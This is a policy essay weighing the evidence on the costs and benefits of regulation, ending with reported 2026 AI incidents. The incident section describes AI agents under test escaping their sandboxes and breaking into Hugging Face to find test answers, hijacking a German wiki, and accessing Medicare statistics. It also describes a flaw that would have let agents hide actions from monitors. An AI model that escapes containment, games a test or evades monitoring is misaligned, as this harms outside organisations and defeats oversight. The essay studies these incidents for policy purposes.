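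Websites offer better data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of companies owned by Google and Facebook. This is direct evidence for the worry that rules entrench large firms. However, the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, persisting only among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely.

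In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare how European and American firms used data. After Europe's privacy law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

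### Why the benefits are harder to count

Several of these figures reflect benefits as well as costs. Websites that use fewer suppliers share their visitors' data with fewer companies, which was the law's purpose. Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more suppliers, so the threat of fines seems to have worked. A firm that stores 26% less data has less for thieves to steal. The apps that remained also became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the app study.

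People also used their new rights. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, the economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that collects data from travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the number of visitors the company could observe fell by 12.5%, because some people refused consent. The company could track the remaining visitors for longer than before.

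These results measure changes in what firms and people did. To weigh them against lost investment, we would need to know how much harm those changes prevented and what preventing it is worth. Lost investment is already measured in dollars, but privacy has no market price. Surveys help only a little. Jia and colleagues cite polls in which 91% of Americans said they had lost control of their personal information, but a worried person might still refuse to pay a dollar a month for more privacy.

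Official statistics can even be misleading. The GDPR requires firms to report data breaches promptly, so reported breaches can rise while actual breaches fall. A rule requiring incident reporting for AI would have the same effect, and a critic could cite the higher count as proof that the rule had failed.

The law's costs also appear sooner than its benefits. A start-up loses its funding in the month an investor walks away, whereas someone whose data a firm never collected avoids an identity theft that might have happened ten years later. Neither that person nor an economist studying the law will ever know the theft was avoided. Janßen and colleagues claim only that whatever privacy benefits the law has come at a substantial cost.

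### Medical devices, where both sides are visible

Researchers can measure safety more directly by counting injuries, when a dangerous product causes enough of them. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Devices in the riskiest class normally need full approval, most in the middle class need only a lighter review that compares them with devices already on sale, and most in the safest class need no review.

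The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), the economist Parker Rogers compared types it had moved with types it had not. After the FDA relaxed the rules, firms, especially small and inexperienced ones, invented more and better devices. More firms entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Rates of serious injury and death from defective devices did not rise measurably, and for some types of device they fell.

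This is the best evidence here that approval before sale can cost a lot and achieve little. Rogers argues that injuries fell because lighter regulation exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. Full FDA approval protects a manufacturer from many state-law claims, so a firm that loses this protection has a stronger reason to make its product safe.

The result supports replacing approval with liability where courts can trace an injury to a device and the manufacturer can afford to pay. Either condition could fail for AI, especially after a catastrophe. The FDA also did not choose devices at random, and presumably relaxed the rules for types that years of use had shown to be fairly safe. The results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if it relaxed them for a new and poorly understood device.

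Matthew Grennan and Robert Town reached a more favourable view of testing in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020). They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open. European regulators required less testing than American ones before stents could be sold, so European doctors got new models sooner but knew less about them. Grennan and Town inferred how much the doctors still had to learn from their choices after a launch, and used this to estimate what the missing information was worth to patients.

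A regulator should extend a test as long as another month of information does more good than the delay does harm. Suppose each month of delay costs patients $10 million, and the first month of testing prevents $30 million in losses from bad choices, the second $15 million and the third $8 million. The best test then lasts two months. Grennan and Town estimate that the United States required close to the best length of testing for stents, and that Europe would have gained from more. They also found that closer monitoring after launch could bring further gains, because regulators could shorten the tests without losing all the information.

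The two studies are compatible because Rogers studied devices for which the FDA had decided it could loosen its requirements, while Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, which doctors thread into the heart. Together they suggest that the right amount of testing for AI depends on how much a test reveals and how quickly monitoring would catch a mistake. Economists can estimate both for stents because hospitals implant them in large numbers and record the results, but nobody has comparable records of cases in which an AI model almost helped someone build a weapon.

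### A threshold in French labour law

Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation. The share of firms that innovate rises with size, but it drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms close to the threshold also respond with less innovation when demand for their products grows, apparently because a successful invention would make them expand and fall under the rules.

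Aghion and colleagues used this pattern and a model of economic growth to estimate that the rules lower total innovation in France by about 5%. Almost all the loss was in small improvements. Firms with a radical invention went ahead anyway because it was worth the cost of crossing the threshold.

AI laws contain many such thresholds, and a firm just under one may hold back a model or split up a project to stay below it. That is a good reason to increase duties gradually with size instead of imposing them all at once. It is a weaker argument against rules for frontier developers, which are usually far past any threshold and stand to earn far more from a better model than the rules would cost them. Labour rules also apply to every kind of work a firm does, so the 5% can't be used as an estimate for a law about testing AI models.

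### Detecting a disaster that did not happen

Laws on frontier models are harder to study this way than the GDPR. They cover only a few companies, which sell worldwide and have no close equivalents among the companies not covered. If a developer follows California's rules for every model it makes, its behaviour changes in Texas as well, so comparing the two states would show no effect. Laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, are easier to study this way because many similar employers operate in states without such laws.

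Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers could not tell whether a rule had prevented a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% in a country without a rule and 0.5% in an otherwise identical country with one. After ten years, the chance that neither has had a disaster is about 86%, so the most likely result is no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of observations from each kind of country.

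Yet if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the rule prevents an average of $5 billion in losses a year. The same researchers could detect a fall in start-up funding within months. A tally of only statistically significant findings will therefore include most of the costs that a safety rule imposes early on but omit its largest possible benefit.

This bias does not prove that the benefit exists, since the same decade without a disaster would probably have followed a useless rule. Some costs are also invisible, such as a cure that a start-up would have found if it had been funded. Most of the GDPR studies stop within a year or two of enforcement, so they miss many effects of this kind.

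The measured costs may also overstate the long-run costs. Italian programmers recovered within days, the drop in venture deals was largest at the start, and most of the increase in concentration among web suppliers had disappeared by the end of 2018. Economists often study the months just after a rule takes effect because the comparison is cleanest then, but this is also when firms are least sure what the rule requires.

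For frontier AI, researchers could usefully measure the steps by which a rule is supposed to prevent harm, as Johnson and colleagues did when they counted suppliers. Under a testing rule, they could check whether companies find a larger number of dangerous flaws before release, whether companies fix them, and whether outside testers then find fewer. These measures would not give the probability of a catastrophe, but a rule that changed none of them would be hard to defend. If the rule covers enough firms, a legislature could make its effects much easier to measure by choosing at random which firms must comply first.

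## What the AI rules already in force have done

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured even the steps by which they are supposed to prevent harm. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception, because it has governed hiring software since July 2023.

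### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer using it must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it on them. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law doesn't require the employer to do anything about a low ratio.

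Few employers have posted an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may believe that its recruiters make the final decision, or may be ignoring the law.

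Companies risk little by ignoring the law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. Publishing an audit with a poor ratio, on the other hand, could help a rejected applicant sue. The city relies mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city received two complaints in two years. City staff checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

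The law was also hard to write, and the city put off enforcement for six months while it revised the rules. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded in *Auditing Work* (2024) that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

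None of these studies found that the law made hiring fairer. Few employers did the work it required, which limited any benefit and probably kept the total cost low. Supporters of regulation can rightly answer that a better law would define its coverage objectively, require inspections and make employers fix biased tools. But the lobbying that weakened this law would also threaten a stronger one, so a forecast for any new AI rule shouldn't assume that lawmakers will pass the best version.

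### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

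The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance. Some of those companies may not have been breaking the law, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

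These requests show that the office can identify companies that have disclosed too little and press them for answers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also has more expert help than critics of government capacity might expect. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office and people can report suspected breaches through new complaint and whistleblower tools.

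The Commission's stronger powers remain untested. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Accounts of enforcement published up to early December describe requests and warnings but no fine or recall. So the Act has produced some documents and answers, but nobody has yet shown that it made a model safer.

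### The postponed high-risk rules

The Act's most detailed duties, which concern high-risk systems such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell firms how to comply. Some national governments had also been slow to appoint enforcers.

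Critics can fairly call this a failure of planning. Lawmakers fixed a date before anyone knew how long the standards would take, and firms that prepared for that date spent money up to 16 months early. The people the rules were meant to protect must wait longer. But the postponement doesn't show that the duties are unworkable, since no firm has yet had to meet them. The same package added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which suggests that lawmakers were revising the Act rather than abandoning it.

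The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule, partly because developers could follow a code of practice that experts had drafted in less than a year. Writing formal standards for thousands of different products takes much longer. If the standards are ready by late 2027, the delay will look like an ordinary correction. A second postponement would be strong evidence that the EU had tried to regulate too many uses in too much detail.

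### Products that reached Europe late

A rule can also cost Europeans access to new products. Several have arrived late or not at all, but the AI Act is a poor explanation for the best-known cases:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information.
- Apple held back its AI features for the iPhone in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European users got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans.
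- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on personal data.

All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, but the Act may still have influenced them, because a company may hold a product back when it expects a law. Companies also have a motive to blame rules they dislike. It seems fairest to attribute these delays to European digital regulation as a whole, and mostly to privacy and competition law.

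American policy has restricted access too. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the United States government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked anyone who was not an American citizen from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. That directive, rather than the AI Act, kept Europeans from using those models that month.

### Three state laws on frontier models

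California's SB 53 is a lighter successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and places most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act started out stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

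| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Required every year | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

The figures for the two California bills come from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model whose computation cost $100 million, the vetoed bill would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million, ten times the present limit of $1 million. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to change the plans of a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, which could face a fine of $600 million in Europe.

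Illinois's SB 315 has the same basic structure but requires audits by an outside organisation. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York had put such a requirement in their bills and then removed it. The final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. All three laws deal with catastrophes, defined by high casualty thresholds or damage above $1 billion. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of these laws does.

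Almost all of the early record comes from California, because New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027 and Illinois enacted its law only in 2026. Developers have published frameworks, as California's law requires. The number of incident reports is harder to find out, because the reports are confidential and the state's first public summary isn't due until 2027.

Publication has already helped outsiders check on a company. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had failed to do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53, breaking such a commitment might have embarrassed the company, but now it may also be illegal. The allegation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, and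 the law will deter little if the state never acts on such allegations.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over a cyberattack its agents carried out in July. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

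It is too early to know whether the case proves that old laws are enough, as opponents of new regulation could argue, because no court has ruled on whether careless AI testing is a public nuisance. The suit also came four months after the attack, and a court order can't undo a catastrophe. Even after a subpoena in September, Bonta's office said it didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That suggests California's disclosure law left prosecutors without much of the information they needed.

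SB 53 has unexpected support from the American Enterprise Institute, the free-market group that also published Rinehart's review of compliance costs. The institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It argues that transparency laws hold developers to their own safety commitments. Enforcing commitments that companies have already made keeps the extra cost low, but it also limits the benefit, which comes mainly from companies that would otherwise have broken or dropped them.

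### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Companies do break or drop such promises, so this benefit could be real. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of the companies on public evidence. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

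A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that counted, so it may have had good security and kept quiet about it. But the public can't tell whether a silent company has good security or poor security, which makes a secret commitment hard to rely on. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the agreement.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and twenty eventually signed. By late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Some of them already had one before Seoul, so the promise can account for only some of the twelve. It probably mattered more as a model for legislation. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment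 and measures to reduce the risk. Lawmakers could adopt these with less opposition because many companies had already accepted them.

Anthropic's experience shows how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. From 2023 its safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company removed the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the economic models of races between companies. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which are easier to maintain under competition but restrain a company less.

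SB 53 was in force by then and did not prevent the change. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks and explain major revisions, but it lets them decide what to promise. Some companies may promise less if they can be penalized only for breaking their own promises. A law that set minimum commitments would close this gap, but officials would have to decide what the minimum should be.

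The federal government still relies on voluntary measures. In spring 2026 a White House official suggested that some AI models might have to be proven safe before release, but the executive order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release. These agreements are an achievement for a voluntary scheme, since government experts can look for dangers while there is still time to fix them. However, they last only as long as the companies consent, and the government can't block the release of a model that fails.

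On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The signers included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the accord commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It carries no legal penalty. Two months later there was no independent assessment of whether the signers were complying, and the record of the 2023 commitments suggests that they will comply unevenly.

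### Is there a patchwork of state laws?

The technology industry's main complaint about state regulation is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. It wants preemption, meaning a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace it. As the White House's AI czar, David Sacks made the same case, citing 1,200 state bills as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions".

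Most of those bills will never become law. In 2025, state legislators proposed 1,136 AI bills and enacted 136, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. The article draws on a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, which found 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12%, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the others do things such as fund research, set up task forces, or clarify that laws against child pornography cover images made with AI.

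This count shows that the figure of 1,200 greatly exaggerates the problem, but states may be passing laws on private AI faster than before. Commonplace also reports that 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 regulate private AI. If that figure uses the same definition as the 33, states passed only seven such laws in the previous two years. A count also treats every law as equal, although one broad law in a large state can cost companies more than a dozen narrow ones.

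Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024, which required extensive reporting on discrimination in areas such as hiring. Critics called it vague and very burdensome, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a narrower law based mainly on notices. Colorado thus corrected its own law without federal preemption, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

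Whether the laws conflict matters most to a company. Complying with two states' laws costs little more than complying with one if both require nearly the same safety framework, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful, and stresses how far they converge. The claim that state laws form a conflicting patchwork is therefore weak so far for frontier models.

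The objection to inconsistent rules is stronger when a company can't satisfy them all by obeying the strictest one. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also argued at a debate that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

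His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The total therefore depends almost entirely on the association's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

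### What a federal law would replace

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage such laws without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. The White House also told Utah state senators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's frontier-model bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

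The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

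Preemption of this kind would also add some regulation, since the bill's compulsory reviews and power of suspension go further than California's law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Someone who wants strong rules might reasonably accept either bill, but not one that removed state duties without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve the conflicting age checks that Schruers gives as an example, because it leaves state protections for minors in place.

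The best argument against even a generous bargain is that Congress may be slow to update its rules. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the debate with Schruers. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. That division makes sense because a state can protect its residents from a deceptive chatbot but can't contain a dangerous model alone.

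On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise under which states could keep rules stricter than the federal law but not weaker ones. This would preserve experiments such as Illinois's compulsory audits, but companies would still face some of the variation they complain about, and courts might have to decide which of two quite different laws is stricter. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

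Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of a bill that sets minimum federal standards, but President Trump could veto it. None of the three speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Until Congress acts, the states will continue to write most of America's binding rules for frontier models. Illinois may provide the first evidence on whether compulsory audits find dangers that companies miss.

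## Incidents and voluntary pauses at AI companies

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of those companies then stopped part of their own work. Like a medical case report of one patient's bad reaction to a drug, these disclosures show that such incidents can happen, but not how common they are or whether stricter rules would have prevented them.

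### What happened and who noticed

The most serious known case began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. In July, agents left the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

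Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

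In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there over two months. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm. Outside researchers made the case public, and Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, which does not rule out pressure from other executives.

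OpenAI's defence was that it saw the wiki as another case of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend, and that it had already published similar examples. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting behaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. That is a fair point, but OpenAI did not need a standard to tell the public what had happened.

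The third case involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics, but no personal health records, from a Medicare website. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, then emailed a report to a publicly listed address.

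| Incident | Access began | OpenAI noticed | Affected organisation knew | Public knew of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public | – | 4 September |
| Medicare website | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July | 21 July |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Some of the later confusion was not OpenAI's fault, as emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the government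 too.

Companies other than OpenAI have also had incidents. In July, Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta later disclosed that one of its systems had also gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation.

These incidents support the premise that AI can harm people who never chose to use it. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the hacking test. It later found that its setup for ChatGPT customers made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. That is a large improvement, but companies run huge numbers of agents. If a behaviour drops from one run in 1,000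 to one in 100,000, a million runs would still produce it about ten times.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from this without knowing how many runs the company searched. Comparing companies is also hard, because OpenAI's high count may reflect weak controls, a thorough search, or both. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* came out when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. It warned that silence from other developers did not mean they had none, and Meta's disclosure followed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, companies that are open about incidents attract more scrutiny than secretive ones.

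### Why the laws mostly did not apply

A California emergency official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena think the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require a report. Most reportable categories require injury, death or enormous damage, and the remaining one requires deception by the model and evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

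They object that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk until someone has investigated it, and reports exist to make that investigation possible. A spokesperson for the California office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but it is a poor reason to exclude an attack that no human directed.

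Europe's law has a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI did file a European report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

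Australia has no compulsory reporting scheme for AI incidents, but its government is considering one, and OpenAI says it would welcome it. The US Congress had not passed such a law by September, and the final version of the Trump administration's AI framework left out a process for public incident reports, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

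### Which controls might have changed the outcome

A licence required only before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI never planned to sell. A licence for training or internal use could have covered that system, but it would be much more intrusive because regulators would have to supervise experiments inside the company.

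Better monitoring seems more promising. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack. Küsters doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because spotting trouble in one agent's record is far easier than raising useful alarms across millions of agents.

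An outside auditor might have asked why the monitors did not cover the most dangerous tests. A pilot review in 2026 provides some evidence that auditors find such gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

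Incident reporting could have helped if it had covered the warning signs in May. A regulator would then have had about six weeks to respond before the attack. Whether it would have responded depends on its staff, and an office with no AI engineers might have filed the report away without acting on it. A duty to report might still have helped inside OpenAI by making someone senior read about the problem.

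If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the warning would have come in August instead of September. The deadline would not have helped in June or July, when neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach. Earlier notice is still useful, because OpenAI's agent had found a weakness in the website that someone else could have exploited. Australia has since closed the site and moved the data, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

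State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test this because Newsom vetoed the bill. The yearly audits it would have required could have exposed the gap in monitoring, but only if the auditors had looked at internal tests as well as products.

### What the pauses cost

The companies' pauses are rare evidence about the cost of restraint. OpenAI first responded to the attack by tightening its controls, which it said in July came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). In August it also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it intended to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. The halt lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest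 planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

A second pause began on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI also stopped internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had agents attack its defences, and it repaired previously unknown flaws that they found. Work resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

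Two other decisions were also costly:

- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

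OpenAI says its work after the attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a price on the pauses. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If a pause pushes all of a company's future growth back by the same number of days, the revenue lost over the following year is about

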